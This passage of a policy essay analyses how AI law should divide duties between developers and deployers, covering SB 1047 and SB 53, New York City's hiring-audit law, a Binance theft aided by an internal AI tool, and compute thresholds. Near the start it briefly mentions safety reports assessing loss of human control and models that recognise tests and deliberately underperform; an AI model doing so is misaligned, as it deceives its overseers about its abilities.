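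A duty to test requires developers to foresee only the kinds of harm a model might cause, not every way it might fail. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of human control over the model. It also considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A company that organises its safety work under these headings can hardly call these kinds of harm unforeseeable. Once developers know that models acquire unexpected abilities, they can also foresee further surprises, which is a reason to test more widely and to repeat the tests after release.

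Model providers find it harder to foresee harms specific to one use, such as those that follow when nurses stop checking a system's ratings. Teichmann therefore has providers look for broad hazards before release, and has those who build or use a system for a particular purpose assess the risks of that purpose, such as doctors relying on it too heavily.

Some people go further and argue that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the tools themselves. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to focus on operators (those who deploy algorithms) because operators make the decisions that matter most to society. This is a sensible rule for most software. A spreadsheet can help someone commit fraud, but nobody proposes requiring its maker to prevent fraud. Rules about use also avoid burdening the many harmless applications of a general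 tool.

Regulating use works when the users are few, identifiable and willing to obey. Hospitals, banks and employers mostly fit that description. Anderljung and colleagues argue that the users of a very capable model do not, because nobody can list them in advance and those who intend the worst harm, such as criminals and hostile governments, are the least likely to obey. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, goes further and argues that once someone has built an unsafe system, a rule about its use cannot bind either the users or the system itself. This overstates the point, since laws against hacking deter some hackers. But a rule about customers' uses would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer was using the OpenAI models involved.

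The operators' case survives for bad decisions about individuals, where the danger depends mostly on the setting.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, and modified versions on which a third party had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

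In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this worry. Researchers told a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

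Yet a gap in one rule is normally a reason to add another. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their proposal, because someone who trains a model to find poisons knows what it is for, and a more specific law can deal with that. Large general models need separate treatment because their developers may not know what the models can do. Newsom's point still holds as a criticism of using computing power and cost to measure danger. Both measures are crude, and some later proposals would cover large AI companies instead of large models.

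Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This partly misdescribes the burden, which would have fallen on developers and some suppliers of computing power. A shop that used a large model to write product descriptions would have had no duties under the bill, and the developer would have assessed the model as a whole, whatever its customers did with it. Newsom was right, however, that the bill would have done little for a patient whom a triage product rates wrongly, because it dealt with catastrophes. California would have needed other laws for ordinary bad decisions.

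Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop. This is a good reason to avoid writing detailed technical requirements into a statute, where they would soon be out of date, but a weaker reason to impose no duties, because developers hold much of the evidence. Anderljung and colleagues propose reporting requirements partly so that regulators can learn what to regulate.

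Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. A year later he signed SB 53, which also places duties on developers.

### Who can afford the precautions

The claim about profit is the weaker of the two in the fifth premise. Teichmann compares the benefit principle to the rule that polluters should pay for pollution. But the bank that saves money on credit scoring also benefits, as does the firm that sells it the software, and Teichmann wants them to spend part of the gain on precautions too. Everyone in the chain therefore has some duty under this principle, which doesn't single out the trainer. A university group that publishes its model for free may earn no money from it.

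A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to test it, but it may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a firm can lose no more than it owns, so the prospect of damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to take care. For a wealthy firm this matters only in very large disasters, but those are the ones that most concern supporters of duties on developers. The limit on what a developer could pay afterwards is therefore an argument for requiring precautions in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

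Competition is another reason to place duties on developers. Safety research is often a fixed cost that a firm pays before it sells anything. In some of the economic models that the same article reviews, more competitors mean fewer sales for each firm, so the research earns a smaller return and firms do less of it. A duty that binds all the leading laboratories reduces the advantage of skimping on safety research.

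The laboratory may also pass its costs on to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a laboratory whose customers pay according to how much text they process. When the laboratory is liable for accidents, its fees rise to cover the expected cost, while investment in safety and everyone's profits stay the same. The result depends on simple assumptions, including that safety costs rise in a straight line, but it suggests that liability can make a company pay for accidents without making it more careful. A duty to run a particular test avoids part of this problem, since the laboratory has to run the test even if its customers end up paying for it. On Calabresi's view, the higher price would not be a failure either, because riskier products ought to cost more.

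Smaller developers have the strongest complaint about cost, because a safety team that is a minor expense for a large laboratory could take up much of a start-up's budget. Wiener responded that the spending thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Duties on the largest trainers may also help small firms that build on their models, by sparing each of them the same basic tests. Teichmann suggests that a small company that fine-tunes an open model should document its limits and test the narrower use, but leave fundamental improvements to the original developer.

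Thresholds do less to protect open research. A start-up or academic group may owe no duties itself but still depend on weights a large company publishes. If the company is responsible for a model it can no longer monitor or withdraw, it may keep the weights private. SB 1047 tried to limit this effect by applying its shutdown requirement only to models under the developer's direct control. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour strict rules for frontier models, call open release an important public good. It lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account.

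One recommendation for models with dangerous capabilities is to delay publishing their weights, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a company usually knows when it has fixed a flaw, but nobody may be able to tell when a dangerous model's weights have become safe to publish. The delay could therefore last indefinitely, which would harm open research. That harm is easier to justify for the few models whose tests reveal a serious danger than for every model above a spending limit.

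## Why deployers need duties as well

The laboratory's duties do not cover the choices a hospital makes when it uses the triage product, and the software firm has little influence over those choices after selling the product.

### What only the deployer controls

The deployer chooses what the system is used for. A hospital might buy the triage product to decide who sees a doctor first, and later start using low ratings to send people home. An error that once made a patient wait an extra hour would then mean that no doctor saw the patient at all. The software firm can forbid this use in its instructions, but it has no staff at the hospital to enforce them. NTIA counts unintended uses among the reasons for holding deployers accountable.

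The deployer also supplies the local data. If hospital staff record a patient's medication only after a doctor has seen the patient, the product will rate every new arrival as if they took no medicine, even though it is working as designed. Razis, in *Deployers and developers*, argues that developers cannot control or reliably anticipate their customers' data, or how customers will use AI in important decisions. Razis manages public policy at Workday, which sells personnel software and would gain if its customers shared the duties. The point still holds for the hospital, because the developer receives no document describing the hospital's record-keeping habits.

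Human review protects patients only if the reviewer has time to think and permission to disagree. If a hospital gives nurses 20 seconds per rating, they will sign every decision but protect patients very little. Nurses also need training. A nurse who knows that the product is weak on unusual heart symptoms will check its rating of a woman with jaw pain more carefully. Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that a meeting of officials, academics and companies in Singapore raised the worry that people feel distant from the workings of an AI system, trust it too much and feel less responsible for the result. An employer, unlike the developer, can counter this through training, staffing and the way it treats people who overrule the system.

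Access rights determine what a system can read or change, and who can give it instructions. They matter most for agents, which can act on a mistake before anyone notices it. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance warned in its *Response to Consultation* that AI incidents can arise from excessive permissions, weak access controls or poor logging as well as from a model's wrong answers. The submission, made to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommended letting agents act only within set limits, for instance by capping transactions, requiring approval for high-impact ones and keeping a way to reverse them.

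The deployer can also stop using the product. A developer that hosts the model can switch it off for everyone, including hospitals where it works well, but may not hear of a problem for weeks. An emergency department can stop using the ratings within minutes if its nurses still know how to sort patients without them. The department has to prepare for this, for example with a written fallback procedure and an occasional shift without the product.

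### Tests before sale and tests in use

A developer's test measures how a system performs on the developer's data. If the triage product correctly rated 95% of patients under 65 but only 80% of older patients, and older patients made up a tenth of the software firm's test cases, the firm would measure an accuracy of 93.5%. In a rural hospital where 60% of patients are 65 or older, the product's accuracy would be 86%. The share of wrong ratings would more than double, from 6.5% to 14%, even though nobody had changed the product and the firm had measured honestly.

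If the firm published results by age, the hospital could work out its own figure. But hospitals differ in many other ways, and the firm cannot report on differences it does not know about. For example, nurses in one department may type full sentences, while those in another use abbreviations that the product misreads.

Razis borrows the OECD's distinction between evaluating AI "in the lab" and "in the field", and concludes that neither can replace the other. A vendor with thousands of customers cannot recreate each customer's conditions. Some US authorities had accepted this by 2024. In a settlement with a company that used AI, the Federal Trade Commission required tests under conditions that closely match actual use. The White House budget office told federal agencies to conduct real-world tests of AI that affects people's rights.

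Systems also change after the sale. Binance lists vendors' updates, shifts in the data, changes in how people use a system and connections to other software as causes. If the laboratory updates its model, the software firm's original test and the hospital's first test both apply to an earlier version. A deployer therefore has to keep checking, though comparing a few dozen ratings each month with what the doctors later found might be enough to reveal a sudden decline.

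Testing in use cannot replace the developer's testing either. It finds an error only after the error has reached a patient, and one hospital may see too few rare cases to notice a pattern. Some dangers also arise outside normal use. The Alignment Research Center told NTIA that testing a system under its intended conditions is not enough, and that testers need to try fine-tuning it and giving it extra tools. No hospital could reasonably run such tests itself.

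Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempted some deployers from assessing their own use of AI. Razis objects that these deployers' customers may then assume someone has dealt with the risks, when only the vendor has examined them. AB 2930, a failed California bill, had a more serious flaw. It let some employers skip the risk assessment, but banned algorithmic discrimination only where a deployer had identified a risk and left it unaddressed. Those employers could therefore have avoided the ban by not checking for risks.

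### The economics of two-sided care

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the American economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed accidents in which the care of both parties matters, such as those between a driver and a pedestrian. The best amount of care for each depends on what the other does. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of both parties' precautions and the remaining harm, so even a useful precaution is not worth taking if it costs more than the harm it prevents. Shavell's approach allows for precautions by both parties, whereas a search for the cheapest cost avoider picks only one. Similar reasoning applies to a developer and a deployer, although the person they might injure is usually a third party.

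In an invented example, 1,000 deployers use one model. If nobody takes precautions, the expected harm (its size times its probability) is 100 at each deployer. The developer can take precautions that cost 10 once and remove 60% of the harm at every deployer. Each deployer can spend 8 on its own precautions, which halve whatever harm remains there.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
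|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Developer only | 10 | 40,000 | 40,010 |
| Deployers only | 8,000 | 50,000 | 58,000 |
| Both | 8,010 | 20,000 | 28,010 |

If the law could bind only one side, it should bind the developer. But even when the developer takes care, a harm of 40 remains at each deployer. A deployer can remove 20 of that by spending 8 on its own care, which lowers the combined cost of harm and care by 12 per deployer, or 12,000 in total. A hospital might not take this care voluntarily, because it pays the 8 while its patients receive most of the benefit.

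Now suppose that developer care removes 95% of the harm. Without deployer care, the total falls to 5,010. Deployer care would halve the remaining harm at each deployer from 5 to 2.5, but would cost each deployer 8, more than three times what it saves. Adding it would raise the total to 10,510.

In general, deployer care is worth adding when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, which means c < H(1 − a)b. Here c is the cost of care to each deployer, H is the expected harm at that deployer if nobody takes care, a is the share of that harm the developer removes, and b is the share of the rest that the deployer removes. With the figures above, deployer care is not worthwhile once the developer removes more than 84% of the harm.

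The formula also supports limiting deployers' duties to serious uses. If developer care removes 60% of the harm, deployer care is worthwhile only where H is above 40. If developer care removes 95%, the threshold rises to 320. H might well be above 320 in an emergency department, but it would probably be below 40 in a shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that deployer care halves the remaining harm, whatever the developer has already done. Suppose a hospital's check would prevent 50 of the original 100 units of harm, but developer care already prevents 45 of those 50. The check then prevents only 5 more units and is not worth its cost of 8. If the check mainly caught errors that arise inside the hospital, it could prevent as many as 40.

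A second set of duties is therefore justified only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs its cost. Requiring hospitals to repeat the laboratory's tests would often fail this condition. Duties concerning purpose, local data and human review are more likely to meet it, because the developer's care has little effect on those matters. Nobody has good estimates of a and b for real products, so a legislature has to judge whether a duty is justified from the kind of harm involved.

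### New York City's hiring law

A law can also go wrong by binding deployers alone. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, which train and maintain the models but have no duties under the law. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

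For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of these employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. They confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, they confirmed audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

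These low figures do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might send its notice only to people who apply. It might also have decided that the law does not cover its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

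The published audit results look suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. A bad result could help someone sue the employer, whereas an employer that publishes nothing faces at most $547,500 a year in fines, by the researchers' calculation.

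The lack of duties on vendors made the audits harder to do well. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to a vendor's training data or the inner workings of its tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors access the algorithm and what evidence they collect. An employer whose audit reveals bias can stop using the tool but cannot retrain the model.

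The city also enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and few checks that the department started itself. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The 17 violations are unproven, but the gap between 17 and one makes it more likely that some of the silence the students met was non-compliance.

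The lack of duties on vendors is only one of several reasons for these results. Local Law 144 would probably have done little better if it had also bound vendors but still let every company decide whether it was covered and relied on complaints for enforcement. The law is good evidence that duties on deployers need a clear scope and an active regulator, but weaker evidence about how much duties on vendors would have added. Those duties could at least have given auditors something to examine.

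### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own account. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job at an invented company, and after several rounds of interviews asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

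Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said the theft may be linked to overly broad access rights the company granted while introducing internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). The exact technical cause is still unknown. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that employees will now get only the information their jobs require, and Binance has invited three outside security companies to audit it.

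The company that trained the model behind the tool could not have set the permissions of Binance's engineers. It might have trained the model to refuse suspicious requests, but requests from a real employee's computer may not have looked suspicious. Binance had named excessive permissions and weak access controls as risks in its submission to the Financial Stability Board before the theft, yet it loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI. A firm that knows about a risk may still neglect it when it is in a hurry, which is a reason to impose a duty instead of relying on guidance.

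Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no model. If he is right, ordinary computer security duties would cover most of what went wrong. A duty on AI deployers could also require firms to review what each tool can access before switching it on.

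Segal also points out that an employee who falls for a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Binance has since tested its staff with simulated attacks, and InternetUA reports that seven who failed received warnings that another failure could lead to dismissal. The warnings may make employees more careful, but they could also make the next victim slower to report an attack, and only the employer can decide how to balance these effects.

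### The Minab strike and the Pentagon dispute

A developer may know even less about how a military uses its model. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

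Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time, which would make Anthropic the developer, Palantir the integrator and the Pentagon the deployer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

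Amodei's statement shows that a developer may be unable to say, months after a disaster, whether its model was involved. It is not evidence that Claude contributed to the deaths. The Pentagon can far more easily find out what the system recommended and who checked it. The case shows who holds the information, but it reveals little about how the EU's AI Act would work, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

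A developer can try to limit by contract how customers use its model, but a powerful customer may refuse. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

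The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Deployers have a legitimate interest in limiting that ability, since no hospital would want a vendor to alter its triage product mid-shift. But a customer that insists on sole control of how it uses a model also removes the developer's means of preventing misuse, so the customer should then take on the duty to prevent it.

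Most customers have less bargaining power than banks. Norhashim observes that banks can negotiate specific terms with developers, partly because the law holds banks directly responsible for failures, while customers with few developers to choose from may have to accept whatever terms they are offered. In both cases the stronger party decides who carries the risk, and the people the system affects have no say in the contract.

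### Small deployers, duplicated work and blurred responsibility

Many deployers lack the expertise to test AI. A clinic with four doctors has no data scientist, so a statistical study of the triage product might cost it 30 instead of the 8 in the model above. If the study saves only 20, requiring it costs more than it saves. The clinic can still take precautions that don't require this expertise, such as using the product only for its stated purpose, limiting who can change its settings and having a nurse question odd ratings. The software firm could also supply a simple test that runs on local records. If that cut the clinic's cost to 8, testing would be worthwhile again.

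Binance proposes that regulators match their expectations to a firm's role and to what it can reasonably test, monitor and change. This standard would suit both Binance and the clinic. Small deployers also depend on developers for information, and Norhashim notes that deployers may demand more than they need when rules leave it unclear who must do what. Exempting small deployers completely would be harder to defend, because a patient with an unusual heart attack is in as much danger at a clinic as at a large hospital.

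Duplicated duties waste effort where two organisations have to study the same risk under the same conditions. Local Law 144 led to similar duplication. In the Cornell study, 18 employers published audits, but they had only 13 different reports between them because some had posted their vendor's report. Applicants who read a vendor's report learned little about the employer that posted it.

Deployers' duties can also overlap with older laws. Razis points out that US employers may not delegate their duty to avoid discrimination to a vendor, and that they must scientifically validate a tool that disadvantages a protected group. Colorado's privacy law already required some businesses to assess automated decisions. A legislature can reduce the duplicated work by letting an employer use one assessment to satisfy several laws. Letting the vendor's assessment replace the employer's would save more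 money, but the tool would no longer be tested where the employer uses it.

The most serious objection is that when several parties are responsible for a danger, each may leave it to the others. The software firm may rely on nurses to catch strange ratings, while the nurses assume that the firm has tested the product. In the model above, suppose the developer knows that hospitals will check the ratings and so removes only 30% of the harm instead of 60%. Each hospital then spends 8 on checks and is left with a harm of 35, so the total is about 43,000. This is worse than the total of 40,010 if the developer had removed 60% and the hospitals had done no checks.

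A model cannot answer for its mistakes, so the responsibility has to go to one of the organisations around it. If the law does not settle which one, each has a reason to blame another. Participants in the Singapore roundtable compared developers to universities, which educate graduates but do not answer for what those graduates do at work. The comparison suits developers, but it overlooks that graduates, unlike models, can answer for their own mistakes.

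A law can reduce this problem by giving each party a definite task. For example, it can require the software firm to test the product on rare symptoms before each release, and the hospital to compare a sample of ratings with the doctors' findings every month. An inspector can then see which of them failed. If the law only tells both to "ensure safety", each can wait for the other. Some disputes will remain. If the firm updates the model in the same week that the hospital cuts its night staff, each may believe that the other caused the next bad rating.

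## What brings a developer under the law

A law that places duties on developers has to define which developers it covers, so that a student who trains a small model for a class project doesn't have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes. The definition can depend on training compute, company size, the capabilities a model shows in tests, or whether the company has released the model to others. Most laws combine two or more of these criteria.

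### Compute and revenue

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and owes most of the duties. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute line and no revenue test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives these figures and dates:

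| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million for most duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | In force from 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Presumption above 10^25, with exceptions both ways | None | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

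California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but its sponsors raised it as a concession to opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York first defined large developers by compute and then adopted California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

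Revenue is a poor guide to danger when a company has nothing to sell yet. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model with 10^27 operations and still not count as a "large" frontier developer. It would have to publish a basic report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from its own use of the model. The Act's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that hides an incident.

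In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 operations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected from its compute, or that it poses no large-scale risk for some other reason. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company that stops just short of the threshold therefore avoids the stricter duties in California but could still face them in the EU.

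A second European figure, 10^23 operations, is a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Models above it that generate language, images or video from text usually do, and their providers have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that put the American threshold in doubt. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure covers post-training, the stages after pre-training.

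Under SB 53 these models are not frontier models, however capable they are. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of them. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three American laws but within the European presumption.

The same threshold may soon cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many of them will be far behind the best. Better algorithms produce more capability from each operation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops separating leading models from ordinary ones.

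Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Regulators who relied on those estimates would have thought that SB 53 covered models it does not cover. They need the developer's own records to know whether the law applies. This weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, which is that their scope is clear. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, for instance, praises SB 53's thresholds for this reason, but their scope is much less clear to anyone outside the company that trained the model.

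California expected to revise its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend changes to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the Legislature must pass a new law to change the definition, which may take longer than the next jump in efficiency. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

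### What follows the company and what follows the model

Kaplan said only "most," so some models may be above the line. One reply to backslashN's post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. A single such model makes the company a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one and sets no time limit. Most of the Act still does not apply to the company's other models.

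| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Covers the company's models below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, but the Act encourages it |
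| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Mostly no |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes |

The first four duties refer to the developer's "frontier models". The ban on false statements uses a definition of catastrophic risk that also depends on frontier models, although it separately requires a large developer to be truthful about whether it follows its framework. The employee protections are in a separate chapter, which defines the same risk by reference to foundation models, a broader category with no compute threshold. An Anthropic safety researcher who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have legal protection, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model. The mismatch may be left over from drafting, because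 late amendments removed models below the threshold from the rest of the bill.

Later training counts towards the total. SB 53 includes both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Suppose a laboratory spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is below the 10^26 threshold when it is released. Six months later, the laboratory spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on an update. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the updated version a frontier model, so the laboratory must publish a report when it releases the update.

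Suppose instead that the laboratory makes two specialised versions from the same pre-trained model, each with 2 × 10^25 operations of further training. It has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, but each version has used only 9 × 10^25, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier model. A developer could split its later training this way to stay below the threshold.

The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A hospital software firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore does not appear to have to count the computing power that company used.

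### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, foresaw much of this problem. Their main example is o1, an OpenAI model released in September 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It performed better when it had longer to reason, so part of its ability came from computation after training, which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and programming and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

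They also doubt that anyone can define training compute well for long. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and a statute has to settle whether the first model's work counts. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the same stretch of training may happen twice. A future model might keep learning after release, and every conversation could then add to its training compute. SB 53 settles how to treat fine-tuning but none of these other questions. States could also answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in another.

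Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Once a company qualified, regulators would look at its activities as a whole, including matters that concern no single model, such as how it guards secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind, because their products change faster than a legislature can describe them. The proposal leaves room for some rules about models and uses, and it is compatible with light duties or strict ones. (Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi, and any such law would cover OpenAI.)

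Kaplan's figures make the proposal more attractive, because Anthropic's spending would bring it under the law, along with its models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total computing power may therefore remain a reasonable sign that it can build frontier models, even after the compute used for a single model no longer indicates what that model can do.

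But efficiency gains will eventually undermine a spending threshold too. If Anthropic can build a leading model for less than anyone expected, a smaller company may later build a similar one on a budget far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should, for now, mainly help the public and the government understand the risks, and the largest companies will usually encounter a new danger first. That is a good argument for using a spending threshold in rules that gather evidence, but a weaker one for using it in rules that prevent harm, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if a small firm built it.

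Spending is also hard to define. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software without building anything like a frontier model. To exclude the carmaker, the statute has to describe which kind of model matters, which brings back some of the difficulty of defining models. Companies could also move their riskiest work into separate firms. SB 53 limits this for its revenue test by counting affiliates, which are firms under common control. A start-up that takes most of its money from a large company might not count as an affiliate.

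California could close most of the gap that Kaplan exposed without adopting the whole proposal. It could keep its current test for which companies are covered but apply the duties to any of their models that are roughly as capable as their frontier models. The governor's office has suggested going much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, those standards would bind the student's start-up as well as OpenAI, so the Legislature would still need some threshold, at least for the expensive duties.

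### Measured capability

A model's capabilities are closer to what lawmakers care about than its compute or its owner's revenue. But somebody would have to test the model before the law applied, and testing is one of the main duties the law is meant to impose. If a statute required safety tests only for models already known to be dangerous, developers would have a reason not to look for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

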